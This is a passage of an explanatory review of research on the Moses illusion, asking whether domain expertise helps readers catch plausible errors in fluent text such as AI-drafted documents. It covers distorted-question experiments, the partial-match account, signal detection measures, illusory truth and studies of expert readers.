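# Does domain expertise protect readers from missing plausible errors in fluent text?

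## How readers miss errors they know to be errors, and how protection is measured

The Moses illusion takes its name from the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", although most of them know that in the Bible Noah, not Moses, took the animals aboard. Psychologists use the broader term "semantic illusion" for cases in which a reader fails to notice a false term in a sentence despite knowing the fact it contradicts.

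The effect matters in practice wherever someone reads a text in order to approve it. Doctors sign letters drafted by software, lawyers file briefs they did not write, and scientists review manuscripts. A good deal of this material now comes from AI systems that write smoothly whether or not the content is true. Organisations count on a domain expert, a person with advanced training or long practice in the field of the text, to catch plausible errors, which are false statements that fit their topic and context well enough to pass on a quick reading. Research on semantic illusions is relevant to that assumption because it separates having knowledge from using it.

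### The distorted-question method

Experimenters start with general-knowledge questions that their participants can mostly answer. They then write a distorted version of each question by replacing one correct term with a related but wrong one. Each participant gets a mixture of distorted and original questions, but never both versions of the same question. A common variant turns the questions into statements and asks whether each is true or false.

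Experimenters warn participants beforehand that some items may be flawed. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, modelled their warning on the earliest experiments. They gave the example of a question about why President Gerald Ford had to resign (he did not) and told participants to write "can't say" for any similar item. Many experimenters also test participants' knowledge at the end with plain questions, such as who took the animals on the Ark, and discard the items on which a participant fails this check. Büttner (2002), in the doctoral thesis *Moses and the Ark*, defines a wrong answer as a semantic illusion only if the experimenter can show that the person had the correct knowledge.

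Erickson and Mattson published the first of these experiments in 1981. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), people who knew the relevant facts still gave the illusory answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions. In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson put the false name at the front of a statement ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked people to judge whether it was true or false. The rate fell to 26.5%, but because both the task and the position of the name had changed, the fall does not show which change mattered. A third experiment tried other names, and the illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon.

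The 52.3% deserves some caution because Büttner's table of studies from 1981 to 2001 shows that it came from only four distorted questions. The two later accounts also disagree about the third experiment. Speckmann and Unkelbach repeat 52.3% for the names other than Nixon, while Büttner's table gives 35.8% for the standard false names and 33.2% for alternatives of similar meaning.

The effect does not depend on those numbers. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave each participant 20 distorted and 20 sound questions in random order, with four possible responses to each: the answer that fits the sound version, a plainly wrong answer, "don't know", and a response for questions that nobody can answer as they stand. The last was the correct response to every distorted question. Their first sample, 98 people recruited on campus, still chose the answer that fits the sound version for 49% of the distorted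 questions. In a second experiment, with 200 Americans online, the rate was 54%. Ignorance explained very little of this, since the rate fell only to 52% when the experimenters dropped every item whose correct term the participant could not supply afterwards.

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, point out that participants who take a knowledge check after the test are tired and have just read the false version. In an experiment described by Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, people who had seen the distorted question later gave the false term as their answer to the plain one 13.8% of the time, against 2.7% for people who had seen the undistorted version. Some of the items that experimenters exclude as ignorance are therefore probably illusions in which reading the false version also changed the participant's later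 answer, which would make the published illusion rates slightly too low.

### The partial-match account

Several simpler explanations have failed. In experiments by Reder and Kusbit, which Kamas and colleagues review, people told to answer the gist of a question were faster and made fewer errors than people told to catch distortions. This counts against the idea that readers notice the wrong name and politely answer what the questioner must have meant, because that extra step should make overlooking a distortion harder than reporting it. Word-by-word reading times gave no sign that readers skip the false word, and if anything readers spent longer on it when they missed it. Studying the relevant facts beforehand helped participants answer faster and know more but did not raise their detection rate, which counts against the idea that the right fact fails to come to mind. Paying participants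 for correct answers shrank the illusion only a little, so indifference is not the main cause either.

The idea of a partial match has held up. On this account, a reader accepts a term because it shares enough features with the correct one, without comparing the two exactly.

1. The words of the question together call up a stored memory. "Animals", "each kind" and "Ark" are quite enough to retrieve the story of the Flood.
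2. The reader makes a quick comparison between the features of each term and what the memory holds in that place. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure who received commands from God that had to do with water. The overlap passes the threshold.
3. If the overlap falls short, the reader flags a possible mismatch and only then inspects the term closely. Nixon shares almost nothing with the story, so he sets off the inspection.
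4. If nothing has raised a flag, the answer comes straight from the retrieved story, and the reader says "two".

Readers apply the exact fact (Noah, not Moses) during the close inspection. A reader may know the fact but never reach that stage. Psychologists call this failure to use knowledge one has "knowledge neglect".

As the account predicts, readers miss a false name more often when it is closely related to the right one. In a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul, listed in Büttner's table, the illusion rate was 29% for closely related names and 16% for less closely related ones. Similar sound can also make a false name easier to miss. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay (2000) asked for the famous line that Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People accepted the jazz musician in Neil Armstrong's place about as often as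 they accepted Moses. Büttner objects that the two men also share fame and nationality, and that the surname alone fits the moon landing exactly, so similar sound may not fully explain the result.

An experiment by Kamas and colleagues provides better evidence that the comparison concerns features. They changed only the question just before the distorted one. When that question drew attention to something that distinguishes the false term ("What sea did Moses part?"), the illusion rate was 30%. When it was irrelevant or concerned something the two figures share, the rate was 41 to 42%. The errors that a professional reader has to worry about are mostly of this kind, with a false term closely related to the correct one, such as a drug from the same class or a judgment from the same court.

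The position of a false term in a sentence also affects whether readers notice it. Baker and Wagner, whose work Büttner reviews, asked people to read short expository paragraphs and underline anything false, a task closer to reviewing a document than answering trivia questions is. One sentence said that doctors let blood with rats, when the correct word was "leeches". Readers found 80% of the false details in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses, presumably because they treat the content of a subordinate clause as background that doesn't need checking.

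Readers tend to take fluency, the ease with which they can read and understand a text, as a sign of truth. Song and Schwarz printed the Moses question in either a clear font or a grey script that was harder to read. In the clear font, 15 of 17 students answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 in the script. But the script also reduced correct answers to an undistorted question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks and pocket knives, again from 15 of 17 to 8 of 15. Difficulty apparently made the students doubt their first answer whether it was right or wrong. The groups were too small for the exact figures to be reliable, though a second experiment with 60 students and a different distorted question had a similar result.

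Beucler and colleagues recently found that readers do not always need slow deliberation to detect a distortion. Participants gave a first answer under time pressure while performing a second mental task, then had as long as they liked to reconsider. Some recognised the distortion in their first answer. Those who missed it were already less confident in that answer than in their first answers to sound questions, so a reader who lets an error through may have a faint sense that something is off. Domain knowledge could therefore help in two ways, by making the quick comparison more discriminating or by making readers more likely to act on their doubt.

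### Three failures that look alike

A missed error looks the same whatever caused the reader to miss it. Suppose a hospital letter contains the sentence "Warfarin thins the blood by blocking the action of vitamin D." The correct vitamin is K. A new clerk will miss the error if he has never learned how warfarin works. A haematologist who misses it almost certainly knows the correct vitamin but failed to notice the wrong one. Suppose the letter also gives the patient's daily dose as 4 mg when the chart lists 3 mg. Both doses are ordinary, so nothing the haematologist knows contradicts the false one, and she could not detect the error without opening the chart.

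Only the haematologist's slip over the vitamin is a semantic illusion. The three errors need different remedies. Teaching would help the clerk but not the haematologist, who needs to read differently. Knowledge and attentive reading are not enough to catch the wrong dose, because someone has to compare the letter with the record. Laboratory studies of the Moses type isolate the failure to notice by using familiar facts and checking that participants know them. Studies of professionals at work seldom isolate it, so a low score may reflect any mixture of the three kinds of failure.

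### Detection, false alarms and sensitivity

Measuring how well a reader catches errors requires both the detection rate and the false alarms. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the reader flags. A reader who flags every sentence has a detection rate of 100% without distinguishing errors from correct statements. False alarms are correct statements that the reader flags as wrong, usually expressed as a share of all correct statements.

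Signal detection theory combines the two. The model assumes that each statement gives the reader some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for false statements than for true ones, with a bell-shaped spread around each average. The reader flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity is how well a reader tells wrong statements from right ones, apart from how readily the reader flags anything, and in the model it is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread:

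d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here "hits" is the detection rate, and z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of 0 means that the reader flags true and false statements equally often. The reader's bias, or criterion, is the separate tendency to flag many statements or few. As Miller and Wolford (1999) explain in a discussion of memory tests, this kind of analysis requires both hits and false alarms, so it cannot be done when a study reports only the errors its readers caught.

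An invented example shows what is at stake. Two readers each work through 20 distorted and 20 sound statements.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted statements flagged | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sound statements flagged | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 45% |
| z(hits) | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| z(false alarms) | −1.04 | −0.13 |
| d' | about 1.56 | about 1.41 |

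B finds more of the errors and discriminates slightly worse. B simply has a lower threshold, and if A were to adopt a similar one, A would catch at least as many errors for about the same number of false alarms. Which of them an organisation should prefer depends on what a missed error costs and what it costs to chase a false alarm; where a miss could injure a patient, B may well be the better choice. (With only 20 items of each kind the standard error of each d' is about 0.45, so a real test of this length could not establish that A discriminates better.)

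In published results too, a higher detection rate can come without a reliable difference in sensitivity, the ability to tell distorted questions from sound ones. Kamas and colleagues compared students who had to answer questions while watching for distortions with students who only had to say whether each question contained one. The second group correctly identified 62% of the distorted questions, against 40% for the first, but also wrongly called 11% of the sound questions distorted, against 5%. Sensitivity did not differ reliably between the groups. Printing the critical word in capitals raised sensitivity a little, but also made students more ready to call a question distorted. Of the four manipulations tested, only first asking a question about a distinguishing feature improved sensitivity without changing how readily students called questions distorted.

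Conversely, a low detection rate can understate how well readers distinguish faulty questions from sound ones. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's second experiment, participants marked an average of 6.46 of the 20 distorted questions and 0.46 of the 20 sound ones as unanswerable. These averages give a d' of roughly 1.5, close to that of the invented reader A, who caught more than twice as many errors. The calculation is crude because it pools people with different thresholds and d' becomes unstable when false alarms are so rare. Still, it suggests that these readers missed most of the distortions partly because they were very reluctant to call a question faulty, even after being told that some were.

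Protection by expertise could therefore mean that experts have higher sensitivity in their own field, or only that they are quicker to object there. A detection rate alone cannot distinguish the two. There are three competing views of what expertise does. The first is that experts stay susceptible because the quick comparison works in a professional field much as it does in general knowledge. Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested this possibility on graduate students in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*. The second is that deep knowledge protects, because specialists remember finer distinctions and so notice sooner that a false term doesn't fit. The third is that knowledge matters less than a checking aim, which means reading to find errors rather than to answer, learn or approve. On this view, even experts miss many errors without a checking aim, particularly when error prevalence, the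 share of the material that contains errors, is low.

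## The case that experts still miss errors in their own field

The case that experts still miss errors starts from the difference between knowing a fact and retrieving it. Readers may not recall a fact while reading, even if they could state it when asked. On the partial-match account, a historian reading about the California Gold Rush recalls what the prospectors were digging for and compares it with the text only if something feels wrong. Training gives her more facts and a firmer grasp of them, but it isn't obvious that it makes her check a sentence that feels right.

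Trusting a sentence because it sounds familiar is usually sensible. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016), in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep*, describe false beliefs as side effects of processes that normally support accurate knowledge. Most sentences that a professional reads about her own field are true, and she does not have time to verify each one. She may have better grounds than a layperson for trusting her first impression, since it is more often right in her field. The habit fails only when a sentence is both false and familiar-sounding, which is rare.

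Defenders of this view need to show only that some errors get past experts who know the relevant facts, and that more knowledge of the same kind would not have helped them catch those errors. This can be true even if experts miss fewer errors than other readers.

### Biologists and historians on each other's ground

In the most direct test, Cantor and Marsh asked graduate students in biology and in history to answer questions from both fields and watch for errors. Some questions contained a false premise, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" The forty-niners were prospectors who went to California for gold in 1849. In an essay for The Conversation, a psychologist who has worked on related experiments gives a biology example: "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?" The correct element is hydrogen.

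In the experiment, biology students and history students were each less likely than the other group to answer distorted questions about their own field. Students were also less likely to repeat an error later if it came from their own field. Each group was expert in one field and untrained in the other, so the difference in answers is hard to explain by easier questions or more careful readers. If the errors in the biology questions had been easier to spot, both groups would have done better on biology, and if the historians had been more careful, they would have done better on both subjects.

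Expertise therefore reduced the illusion but did not remove it. Students still answered some distorted questions in the subject they were training to practise professionally, even when Cantor and Marsh printed the errors in bold and underlined them. A biologist could apparently read the underlined word "helium" and still answer the question about the number of oxygen atoms. The students had probably not skipped the false words. The word-by-word reading times that Kamas and colleagues review had already suggested the same about readers of general-knowledge questions.

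Cantor and Marsh conclude that people often use rules of thumb to judge whether a claim is true instead of recalling what they know, and that experts sometimes do this too. They chose material that the students had probably seen many times and knew especially well, so it should have been the knowledge most likely to come to mind unprompted.

The strongest evidence here is the errors that experts miss in their own field. A historian who overlooks an error about cell biology may never have known the right answer, so the difference in misses between experts' own field and the other one probably reflects some ignorance as well as knowledge neglect. Ignorance is a poor explanation when a biologist misses the helium error.

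The benefit of expertise is harder to interpret, since it may reflect greater sensitivity to errors or only a lower threshold for calling something an error. The students' lower rate of repeating errors later doesn't settle which, because someone who knows the Gold Rush well is more likely to write "gold" on a later test whether or not she noticed "oil" the first time.

The claim that expertise "did not eliminate the illusion" is also imprecise, since it would be true whether experts missed one error in twenty or eight in twenty. The experiment is good evidence that knowledge alone doesn't make a reader immune, but much weaker evidence of how often experts still miss errors.

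### Errors that readers take away from stories

A reader who knows that a one-sentence trivia question may be a trick can inspect every word. Other studies use longer texts, in which participants read short fictional stories that mention both true and false facts about the world. In one story, described in The Conversation, a narrator with a summer job at a planetarium correctly refers to Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon but wrongly says that Saturn, rather than Jupiter, is the largest planet. Participants then take a general-knowledge test that covers those facts. Reading the true ones improves their answers, while reading the false ones makes them less likely to answer correctly and more likely to give the wrong answer from the story.

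Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, tested participants' general knowledge two weeks before they read stories that contained factual errors. After reading, participants reproduced errors from the stories on questions they had previously answered correctly, even those they had answered with the highest level of confidence. The false details had as large an effect on facts that participants had known as on facts they had not.

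That last result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that knowledge protects readers. The participants were not experts, but a fact that someone gets right with complete confidence is about as close to expert knowledge as a single fact can be, and it gave no measurable protection. The result also means that a missed error can do more harm, because a reviewer who misses it may later repeat it. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, reported that errors from distorted questions carried over in the same way.

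Two obvious remedies made people repeat more errors. The researchers first supposed that readers lacked the time to notice the errors, so they played the stories as recordings and slowed them down. According to *Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge*, people repeated more of the errors at the slower pace. Next, the researchers printed the critical details in red and told readers to pay special attention to them. According to The Conversation, readers did pay more attention, but they repeated the errors more often. Both findings fit the graduate students' results with underlined words. Spending more time or attention on a false detail seems to strengthen readers' memory of it unless they also compare it with what they know.

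Making the correct fact fresh in the reader's mind had mixed results. In one experiment in *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, participants studied the correct answers either a few minutes or a week before reading the stories. In two others they had to retrieve the answers from memory instead. As the title indicates, recent study protected them and retrieval did not. A practising expert is usually closer to the people who retrieved the facts. She uses what she knows every day but seldom opens the textbook a few minutes before she reads a document. (Recent study may also have helped people by leaving the right answer fresh for the final test. It need not have made them notice the error, and in the older experiments with distorted questions, studying the facts beforehand did not raise the detection rate.)

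Participants repeated fewer errors when the researchers had them judge each sentence for errors as they read. Yet The Conversation reports that they caught only about 30% of the errors in this task, when their prior knowledge should have allowed them to catch at least 70%.

These experiments are limited evidence about professional review for two reasons. People read fiction for the story and may not expect a character to get the facts right, whereas they don't read a contract or a discharge letter that way. Most of the experiments also measured what readers later wrote on a test, which depends on memory as well as noticing. The 30% figure partly avoids both problems because it counts errors that readers flagged when told to find them, but the readers were still non-experts reading a story.

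### Repetition and the feeling of truth

Knowledge may also fail when a false statement has become familiar. People judge statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements, then judge the truth of a longer list that mixes those statements with new ones. The usual explanation is fluency, because repeated statements are easier to read. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes the effect as robust across kinds of content and across ages from 5 to 80.

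Ease of reading is a reasonable guide to truth in many settings. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out that people who choose trustworthy friends and newspapers tend to meet true claims more often than false ones, so the claims they find familiar are more likely to be true.

Researchers long assumed that repetition would not persuade people of a claim they knew to be false, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this assumption by including statements about things participants knew. Repetition made those statements seem truer too. A later paper, *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, extends the finding from trivia to a contested public question, but its endorsers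 are people who accept climate science and need not know much about it.

The 2015 paper also compared two models of how a person decides that a statement is true. Both use the same quantities. K is the probability that the person retrieves the relevant fact, F is the probability that ease of reading settles the matter, and G is the probability of guessing "true" when neither helps. In the fluency-first model, people consult their knowledge only if the statement fails to feel easy. In the knowledge-first model, ease of reading matters only if retrieval fails. For a false statement, the probability of judging it true is then:

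Fluency first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether fluency or knowledge comes first. Suppose an expert retrieves the right fact 90% of the time (K = 0.9) and guesses "true" half the time when stuck (G = 0.5), and repetition raises her chance of relying on fluency (F) from 0.1 to 0.2. If fluency comes first, her chance of accepting the false statement rises from 14.5% to 24%. If knowledge comes first, it rises from 5.5% to 6%. Perfect knowledge (K = 1) would remove the problem under the knowledge-first model, but under the fluency-first model she would still accept a false statement whenever it felt easy enough.

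The 2015 data fitted the fluency-first model better, and for a decade this was among the best evidence that knowledge doesn't protect readers. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, have since weakened that evidence considerably. They found that different combinations of values in the original knowledge-first model gave identical predictions, so the data could not determine which combination was right. They also doubted the model's assumption that people retrieve a fact as easily when they read a false statement as when they read a true one. "Desert animals are often nocturnal, which means they sleep during the day" matches what a reader has stored, which helps the reader recall it. The same sentence with "night" in place of "day" matches less well, and the reader must also work out that the two conflict. When Shechter and Klauer repaired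 the model and refitted seven existing data sets, including those from 2015, neither model fitted clearly better.

Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments to distinguish between the models. In the first, 198 people online judged 120 statements, some true, some plausible but false, and some wildly false. They measured the effect of repetition as the average rise in "true" answers divided by how much that rise varied between people. The effect was 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for wild ones. Repetition had less influence where people were surest, but it still had some. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, and the fluency-first model fitted them poorly.

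The second experiment, with 126 students in Freiburg, used hints. For instance, before judging whether a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, some students read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. A relevant hint made students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but it did not change the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit the data better than its rival, although this time its fit was imperfect.

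Shechter and Klauer also question how much participants in the 2015 study knew. One criterion counted a falsehood as "known" if as few as 60% of a separate group had answered it correctly. Another check showed participants the true and false versions together and asked which was right, which is easier than judging the false version alone.

Their results suggest that people rely on knowledge over fluency when the relevant fact comes to mind, but that it may not come to mind when it is needed. In the repaired model, people can retrieve a fact less often when they face a false statement than when they face a true one, and the difference was reliable in some of the data sets. An expert may therefore be able to state a fact when asked, and recognise it at once in a correct sentence, yet fail to use it to catch an incorrect one. It now looks doubtful that fluency overrides knowledge as a general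 rule, but there is somewhat more support for the more modest claim that a false sentence is a poor reminder of the fact that refutes it.

### Confidence as a reason to check less

A reader who doubts her grasp of a passage can slow down or look something up. A chapter on illusions of competence in the National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) makes the general point that people allocate their time and energy according to how they rate their own knowledge and skill. If experts rate theirs too highly, they will put in too little effort where they need it. Psychologists speak of an "illusion of knowing", which *The Illusion of Knowing in Metacognitive Monitoring* describes as the mistaken belief that one has understood something.

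In Glenberg and Epstein's *Inexpert Calibration of Comprehension* (1987), students with varying amounts of training in physics and music theory read texts from both fields. They rated how confident they were that they could judge inferences from each text, and then judged them. The more expertise students had in a field, the less well their confidence matched their performance in it. The students seemed to base their confidence on whether they considered themselves physicists or musicians, and to pay little attention to how well they had understood the particular text.

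Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how well they knew various terms, some of which the researchers had made up. People who thought highly of their own financial knowledge claimed to recognise more of the invented financial terms, and their actual knowledge did not account for this. Warning people that some terms were fictitious did not eliminate this pattern. In another experiment, the researchers led people to feel more expert in geography, and those people then claimed familiarity with more places that do not exist.

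Neither study measured semantic illusions. An invented term contradicts nothing the reader knows, and someone who feels expert may not be a domain expert. But the studies do give a reason to doubt that experts will sense when they need to check. A specialist who feels confident reading every document in her field will probably check a weak passage no more closely than a strong one.

### From graduate students to working experts

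Sceptics can fairly object that graduate students are early in their careers, and that a professor with decades of experience in American history may be much better protected than they were. Defenders answer that the questions did not require decades of study. The students already knew that water contains hydrogen, and a professor's longer experience would not help her on a test of that fact. Seniority would make a large difference only if long experience changed how people read as well as what they know. It may, but an experiment on students cannot settle that. Defenders can also point to practising clinicians who miss errors in AI drafts, though such misses have several possible causes.

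The breadth of the fields also supports the sceptics. "Biology" and "history" are university departments, and a student of medieval France is not an expert on California in 1849, so some of the misses counted as inside the field may lie well outside the student's own specialism. The experiment is therefore a better model of a general reviewer, such as a physician who checks a letter about another physician's specialty, than of a specialist who reads about the subject of her own research.

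The task was also unlike professional reading. People reading a distorted question usually don't need the false term to answer it. They can say that a water molecule has one oxygen atom even if the question misnames the other two atoms, or that the forty-niners were in California even if it misstates what they were looking for. A professional often has to use the details in a text, and a wrong one may then produce a result that makes no sense. When Kamas and colleagues removed the need to answer, students found more of the distortions but also raised more false alarms. A task that combines answering with watching for errors may therefore make experts look worse than they would if they only had to review the text.

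Here, too, defenders can reasonably reply that the graduate students had help that reviewers of real documents don't get. The students knew to look for errors, had only one sentence to inspect at a time, and in one condition saw the errors in bold, underlined type. Reviewers also have to approve the whole document, including background details they never use. It is hard to say which set of differences matters more, so the laboratory miss rate could either overstate or understate the rate in offices.

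The remaining miss rate may be real but too small to matter, depending largely on how many errors a reviewer faces. If an expert catches 90% of the errors that she has the knowledge to catch, and each catch is independent, she has a 90% chance of clearing a document with one such error, but only a 59% chance with five. An organisation could tolerate that if most of the missed errors changed no decisions, and experts may well be better at catching consequential errors. None of the experiments with distorted questions or stories tests whether they are, because the errors in them had no consequences for anyone.

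## The case that deep knowledge protects readers

People who believe that deep knowledge protects readers think that understanding a sentence already involves testing it against what one knows. They therefore dispute the partial-match account's claim that readers inspect a term closely only after something has felt wrong. In their view, readers resist a false statement about a well-learned fact even when nobody has asked them to check it. An expert would then have an advantage that requires no suspicion and little effort, because most sentences in her field touch on something she has learned well.

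### Checking as a part of understanding

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, developed this position in response to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. Gilbert held that people first accept whatever they understand and can reject it only afterwards, with effort they may be too busy to make. In his experiments, people who learned while doing a second task that certain statements were false often judged those statements true later. But the statements were about things like an imaginary animal called a "glark". Readers had no knowledge of glarks to check the statements against, so the experiments could not show what happens when readers have relevant knowledge.

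Richter and colleagues also give a reason to expect early checking. To understand a sentence, a reader builds a mental picture of the situation it describes, partly from what she already knows. Someone who reads "Fire trucks are green" probably has a red one in mind before she reaches the last word. Noticing the clash takes little effort because both colours are already active in her memory, though resolving it may take more.

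Their first experiment repeated Gilbert's procedure with real facts. Twelve students rated 288 short statements. The experimenters picked out some on which the raters agreed almost completely and felt sure ("Perfume contains scents", "Soft soap is edible") and others on which they split evenly and felt much less sure ("Krypton is a noble gas", "Toothpaste contains sulfur"). Another 36 psychology students then read 96 of these statements, each followed by the word "true" or "false". Half the time a tone sounded while that word was on the screen, and the student had to press a key. Later the students answered yes-or-no questions about the statements, with 1.4 to 2.4 seconds for each.

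The tone affected memory for falsehoods mainly where students' knowledge was weak. Accuracy on those false statements fell from 55% without the tone to 45% with it. On false statements that contradicted strong knowledge, accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy on true statements did not fall in either case. Strong knowledge therefore made these students much less vulnerable, but an experiment of this size cannot show that it made them immune.

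The students seem to have done some of their checking during the first reading, rather than just answering the easy questions from general knowledge at the end. When the time limit was short, their accuracy on well-known facts held up better for statements they had read earlier than for new ones.

A second experiment, with 38 students, tested whether knowledge protects readers only when they are trying to judge truth. It used only well-known facts and gave no "true" or "false" labels. Some students had to remember whether each statement was true, while the rest only had to memorise the statements. The two groups later judged truth about equally well, and 82% of answers were correct whether or not the tone had sounded. This is consistent with the claim that knowledge protects readers even when they aren't trying to check, but the evidence is weak. The researchers calculated that they had only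 a 58% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for if it was medium-sized, and they acknowledge that the memorising students may have judged the statements anyway.

### Interference in a spelling task

For stronger evidence, Richter and colleagues needed a task in which truth was irrelevant. They adapted the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue because they cannot help reading the word. In their version, 32 students saw three-word statements one word at a time and, at a signal, judged whether the word on the screen was spelled correctly. In the critical trials, the signal came at the last word, which made the statement true or false. If readers automatically reject falsehoods, that rejection should interfere with answering "yes" when the last word is spelled correctly but makes the statement false.

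Students took 893 milliseconds on average to approve a correctly spelled word that completed a false statement, compared with 744 when it completed a true one. Rejecting a misspelled word also took longer in false statements, but only by 46 milliseconds. In a repetition with 37 students and faster presentation, answers were slower when they conflicted with the truth of the statement. "Yes" was slower than "no" in false statements (912 against 790 milliseconds), and "no" was slower than "yes" in true ones (758 against 697). Surprise at an unexpected word cannot easily explain this pattern, since it ought to slow both answers. The researchers also found no reliable difference between true and false statements in how closely the first and last words were associated in large collections of text, so the false statements did not simply combine less related words.

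The students had therefore registered the falsehoods while doing another task. But a delay of about a seventh of a second does not show that they consciously noticed an error, and nobody asked them whether anything in the statements was wrong. A reviewer who hesitates that briefly over a false sentence may well read on.

Checking for truth may also not be fully automatic. Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues (2013), in *Validating the truth of propositions*, had people read simple sentences and then respond to the word "true" or "false" when it appeared. People responded faster when the word correctly described the sentence, a sign that they had judged it. But this happened only when other tasks, mixed in among the sentences, had put them in an evaluative frame of mind. Wiswede and colleagues call this checking "conditionally automatic", whereas people process the meanings of words and the relations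 between them whatever the task. If they are right, readers always process the links in meaning that make Moses seem to belong on the Ark, but they run the check that could reject him only when they are in an evaluative frame of mind.

A spelling test might itself put readers in a critical frame of mind, because it asks for one verdict of right or wrong after another. Supporters of the view that readers check routinely have since used judgments that avoid this problem, such as whether the last word has changed colour, and count those studies in their favour. The disagreement remains open, but the experiments provide fairly good evidence that readers can reject a falsehood quickly and with little effort when they know the fact well and are reading at least mildly critically.

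### When knowledge is ready for use

Richter and colleagues expect readers' checking to work when the relevant knowledge comes easily to mind, connects with other knowledge, is held with some certainty and bears on the truth of the sentence. When that knowledge is less prominent in memory, they accept that a reader may take in even a statement she knows to be false.

Expertise should help to meet these conditions. A cardiologist uses the facts of her specialty every week, connects them to one another and feels sure of them. She can also replace a wrong answer with the right one. Most people sense that "Apple trees bloom in December" is false, but few could say exactly when they do bloom, as a fruit grower could. Having a replacement seems to matter. In experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov that Richter and colleagues review, people learned facts about a stranger while doing a second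 task. If they had learned that "This person is a liberal" was false, they could later reject it, since its being false suggests that the person is a conservative. They did worse with "This person walks barefoot to work", because knowing that it is false doesn't tell them what the person wears.

Richter and colleagues also suggest that readers pick up errors from stories because people absorbed in a narrative suspend disbelief and temporarily stop checking what they read. That would be another reason not to apply the story experiments to professional reading. The explanation does not cover distorted questions, because a single trivia question is too short to absorb readers in this way.

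Knowledge can also make a reader less dependent on the writer's reputation. *When does source information help?* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants judged statements attributed to more or less competent sources. Participants were more inclined to believe the more competent sources, but the difference was much larger for uncertain statements than for clearly true or clearly false ones. A specialist should find fewer statements uncertain in her own field, and so have less need to rely on trust in the author.

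### Why finer distinctions should weaken a partial match

The argument from finer distinctions is that a false term will often look wrong to an expert. If it didn't, quick checking would be of little use to her. A layperson may know warfarin and heparin only as drugs that thin the blood, so either name seems to fit a sentence about the other. A haematologist knows that warfarin is taken as a tablet, needs days to reach its full effect and acts through vitamin K, while heparin is injected, acts quickly and doesn't act through vitamin K. "Heparin tablets" ought to look wrong to her, much as Nixon on the Ark looks wrong to everybody else.

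Suppose, using invented numbers, that readers accept a term when at least 70% of the features they compare match those of the correct term. A layperson who knows four features of each drug, three of them shared, finds a 75% match and accepts the wrong term. A haematologist who knows twelve features of each, five of them shared, finds a 42% match and rejects it.

The calculation assumes that the haematologist compares all twelve features. In a quick comparison, she may consider only the three or four that the sentence brings to mind, and the drugs may well share those. She has also learned more ways in which the drugs are alike, for example that both can cause dangerous bleeding and that surgeons need to know about either. If the drugs shared nine of her twelve features, the overlap would be 75% again and her training would not have helped. Finer distinctions protect her only if the sentence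 reminds her of the features that differ. A sentence about tablets or vitamin K does, but one that just lists "anticoagulation with heparin" among a patient's past treatments may not.

Psychologists have so far inferred this benefit of expertise from related findings and have not tested it directly. The closest support comes from an experiment by Kamas and colleagues, in which first asking people about something distinctive, such as the sea that Moses parted, reduced the illusion. This indicates that distinguishing features help when they are fresh in mind, but the experimenters supplied them, and an expert would have to recall them without that help. In their review, Speckmann and Unkelbach also mention that differences in how readily people retrieve knowledge from long-term memory affect how often they fall for the illusion. Graduate students showed a smaller illusion in their own field,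 as the argument predicts, but this would also have happened if they had simply known more of the facts.

Experimenters could test this argument directly by asking specialists and laypeople to rate how similar each false term is to the correct one, then checking whether those who rate the terms as less alike find more of the errors. If the argument is right, the ratings should account for most of the specialists' advantage. If specialists did better even on pairs they rated at least as similar as laypeople did, the advantage would have to come from something else, such as quicker recall or more careful reading.

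### First answers that are already correct

If people can use their knowledge without deliberate effort, some should spot a distorted question at once. Beucler and colleagues designed their two-response method to test this. Participants first memorized the positions of four crosses in a three-by-three grid. They then had five seconds to answer a trivia question by choosing one of four options, including "This question can't be answered in this form". After rating their confidence and recalling the grid, they answered the same question again with no time limit. The researchers discarded every trial in which a participant missed the deadline or got the grid wrong, since the participant might have stopped to think.

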